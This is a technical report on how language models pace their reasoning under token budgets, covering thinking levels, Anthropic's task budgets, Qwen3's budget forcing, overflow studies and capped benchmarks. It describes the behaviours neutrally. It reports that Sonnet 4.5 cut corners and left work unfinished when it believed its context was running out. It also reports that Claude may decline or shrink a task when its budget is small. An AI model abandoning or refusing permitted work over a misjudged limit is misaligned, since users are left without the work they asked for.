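A low thinking level does not rule out a very long response. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes used more than 60,000 thinking tokens on trivial prompts at the low level. Some responses contained about 64,000 thinking tokens and no answer, so the user suspected that an internal limit had cut the model off while it was still reasoning. The same prompts caused no such spikes on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the minimal level. One user's logs can't establish how common the problem is, and the search tool, which was on during the affected calls, may have contributed.

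### Task budgets for agents

Anthropic offers a task budget to guide the length of a whole task, which an effort level does not specify. The budget is a number of tokens for everything an agent does in response to one user message. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the feature, which is in beta on most current Claude models. Throughout the run, the service inserts a marker with the number of tokens left, so that Claude can pace itself and finish with a summary or progress report before the budget runs out. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained received similar messages.

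The count includes the results that tools return, as well as the tokens Claude writes. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some software for security problems:

| Request | Tool result | Written by Claude | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The agent finishes with most of its budget unspent, so in this example the countdown is not what ends the run.

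A task budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. The output maximum does not limit the total for a task, because it applies to each request separately. With a maximum of 128,000 tokens per request, an agent that makes ten requests could generate up to 1.28 million tokens without being cut off.

Anthropic has a separate feature for enforcing a spending limit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how to set a maximum cost for a session on Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, which does not support task budgets. The platform pauses the session when its spending reaches the limit. According to Avilla, the feature exists because an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost". For example, a research agent can go on to fetch another hundred pages, and a coding agent can retry an unreliable test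 all night.

### When the model believes it has less room than it does

A model that paces itself by a count of its remaining tokens will stop too early if the count is too low. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described such a case in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). As Sonnet 4.5 approached the estimated end of its context window, it summarized its progress and rushed to finish the task, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving work incomplete when it still had plenty of room. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left.

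To work around the problem, Cognition turned on a context window of one million tokens but kept actual use below 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. The agent could use about as many tokens as before, so only the apparent limit had changed. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was wrapping up because of the limit it believed it had, not the real one. However, the evidence comes from an engineering report, not a controlled experiment, and Cognition did not publish how often the model stopped early before and after the change.

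Anthropic's documentation describes a similar effect in later models. The June 2026 version of *Task budgets*, which covered Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, warned developers not to deduct the tokens in the conversation they send back with each request, because the service already does so. After an agent with a 100,000-token budget has used 30,000 tokens, the countdown should stand at 70,000. Deducting those tokens twice would leave about 40,000, and Claude would wrap up earlier than the budget allowed.

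This is a false budget like those Zavidnyi and colleagues tested, except that it counts down. The warning gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

The same page also warned about budgets that are accurate but far too small. Given 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, Claude might decline the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic therefore advised developers who saw unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. Such a refusal is useful if the budget is a real limit, but not if the developer only guessed at the number.

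The November 2026 version contains neither warning. It still tells developers how to avoid double counting, so the omission is only weak evidence that newer models behave differently. This version also describes another way the countdown can run low. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the countdown still includes earlier parts of the conversation that remain in the context. If the first task used 60,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, the second would apparently start with about 40,000 showing. Developers who give an agent several tasks in one conversation may therefore see it stop early on later ones.

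Anthropic suggests choosing a budget by running typical tasks without one and recording how many tokens they use. A sensible starting point is the 99th percentile of those counts, which only one task in a hundred exceeds. With a budget that large, most tasks should finish before the countdown has much influence.

### What developers disclose about training

The guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google explain how to use these settings but not how the companies trained their models to respond to them. Developers of open models publish more about training. Naver reported which budgets it used to train HyperCLOVA X THINK, and the Kimi Team described how it alternated between capped and uncapped training.

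*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a thinking budget that is enforced by software, so the model does not have to learn to stop within it. The team trained the model on examples with and without thinking so that users could switch between the two. When the model reaches the budget a user has set, the software inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and the model must now answer, followed by the end-of-thinking token. This method is called budget forcing. The team did not train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning but found that it could, and its accuracy on mathematics, programming and science rose smoothly as the budget grew.

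As in other tests that force thinking to end, these results do not show when Qwen3 would have stopped thinking by itself. The team expected accuracy to keep improving beyond 32,000 output tokens but left testing this for later work.

### Asking open models to stay within 8,000 tokens

Outside researchers have tested how well smaller open models respond to a number in the prompt. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave programming problems to seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including three Qwen3 models. The software capped each response at 32,000 tokens. The researchers counted a response as an overflow if it reached the cap before the model ended its reasoning, which left no code to test.

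Most models rarely overflowed on simple programming tasks, but some overflowed on more than half of the problems in harder benchmarks. Among the Qwen3 models, overflow fell sharply as size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers then added a sentence to each prompt asking the model to use no more than 8,000 tokens for reasoning. OLMo3-7B improved the most, with the share of its responses that reasoned past 8,000 tokens falling from 36 to 22 percent. Most other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B got worse. The starting Qwen3.5-4B model in the false-budget experiment responded just as weakly.

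Telling Qwen3-8B to briefly consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices, instead of reasoning step by step, cut its overflow from 21.4 to 3.6 percent with similar accuracy. Qwen3-32B had seldom overflowed before, and its accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points under this prompt and another that asked for brevity. The 8,000-token prompt largely preserved its accuracy.

In 94 percent of the unfinished responses, the model was repeating the same text in a loop. A loop had to span at least 2,000 characters and include at least three full cycles. Among responses that used more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning and still produced an answer, 99 percent contained no loop. Raising the cap would therefore prevent few of the failures, because a model that is repeating itself at 32,000 tokens will probably still be doing so at 64,000 and stop only when it is cut off.

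Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, which may have made loops more common. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model that starts to repeat itself has little chance of breaking out. In its usage notes for Qwen3, Qwen advises against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. The overflow rates may therefore be higher than users would see at the recommended settings. The comparison between prompts is less affected, because every prompt used the same decoding method.

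Budget forcing gave much firmer control. The researchers tried limits from zero to 28,000 thinking tokens. A moderate limit improved the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B by almost 20 points. For Llama-R1-8B, tokens generated per correct answer fell from roughly 300,000 to 61,000. The best limit differed greatly between models: OpenReason-7B did best on average with no explicit reasoning, while the larger Qwen3 models kept improving on hard problems as the limit rose. The researchers picked each model's best limit after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains.

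### Why capped scores do not test stopping

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compared larger released models at a budget of about 2,000 tokens. Some of their results on AIME 2025 show what such a budget does to models that normally reason for much longer:

| Model | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2,048 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2,048 | 0.0% |
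| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,039 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,020 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,714 | 36.7% |

A mean of exactly 2,048 tokens suggests that every response hit a cap at that length, so we don't know how long the responses would have been without it. The accuracy figures are useful for estimating how many problems these models would solve within 2,048 tokens, but they contain almost no information about when the models stop.

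If the limit isn't in a model's input, the model can't adjust the length of its response to fit, whether the software interrupts the response at the cap or trims it there afterwards. A test of whether a model stops on its own has to let responses run past the limit.

Zeng and colleagues use the comparison to show the strength of their training method, which shortens reasoning by discouraging tokens that it identifies as redundant. After this training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 1,476 tokens and 62.7 percent accuracy across four math benchmarks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,586 tokens and 54.4 percent. Although the average lengths are similar, the two models had different limits. The trained model could use up to 8,192 tokens on any problem, so it could use fewer on easy problems and more on hard ones. Gemini appears to have been unable to do this. The budget also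 did not apply in the same way to every released model, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME.

The 8,192-token cap also constrained the starting models. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so the cap probably cut off many of its responses. As in other experiments with low test caps, the starting model might have outperformed the trained one with a higher cap.

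### What users can measure from outside

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of a model's reasoning but return the number of thinking tokens for each response. Anthropic's figure counts the full reasoning even when the user sees only a summary. These counts are enough for several tests of when a model stops reasoning.

A researcher could run the same agent tasks with no task budget, with a budget of 200,000 tokens and with a budget of 40,000, always with a high output maximum. Any difference in where the runs end would come from the model's response to the budget. Checking the finished work would show whether the runs with smaller budgets were more efficient or just less complete. Another test could check whether Claude is unaware of its output maximum. If it is unaware, raising the maximum from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens should not change the lengths of responses under 16,000 tokens, apart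 from random variation.

Even careful measurements of Claude, GPT or Gemini wouldn't show what caused the behavior, because users can't run the starting model for comparison. If a released model solves a problem in 5,000 tokens, nobody outside the company can tell whether the starting model would have used 30,000, or whether training with a tight cap removed reasoning that would help on harder problems.

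The size of the training cap matters just as much. A test at 128,000 tokens examines how stopping generalizes only if the model was trained with a smaller cap. If the cap was 500,000, the test is well within the range used in training. Developers do not publish the training cap in their guides, and a service's maximum output is a poor substitute because it also depends on cost and server load.

A graph of token use at each effort level has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether the model stops on its own or the service stops it. If token use rises steadily from low to max, the setting works on average. But a developer could produce that rise by penalizing length more heavily at lower levels, by training the model to imitate a separate model for each level, or by having the service insert the end-of-thinking token at a different point for each level. Only the first two methods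 change when the model itself stops.
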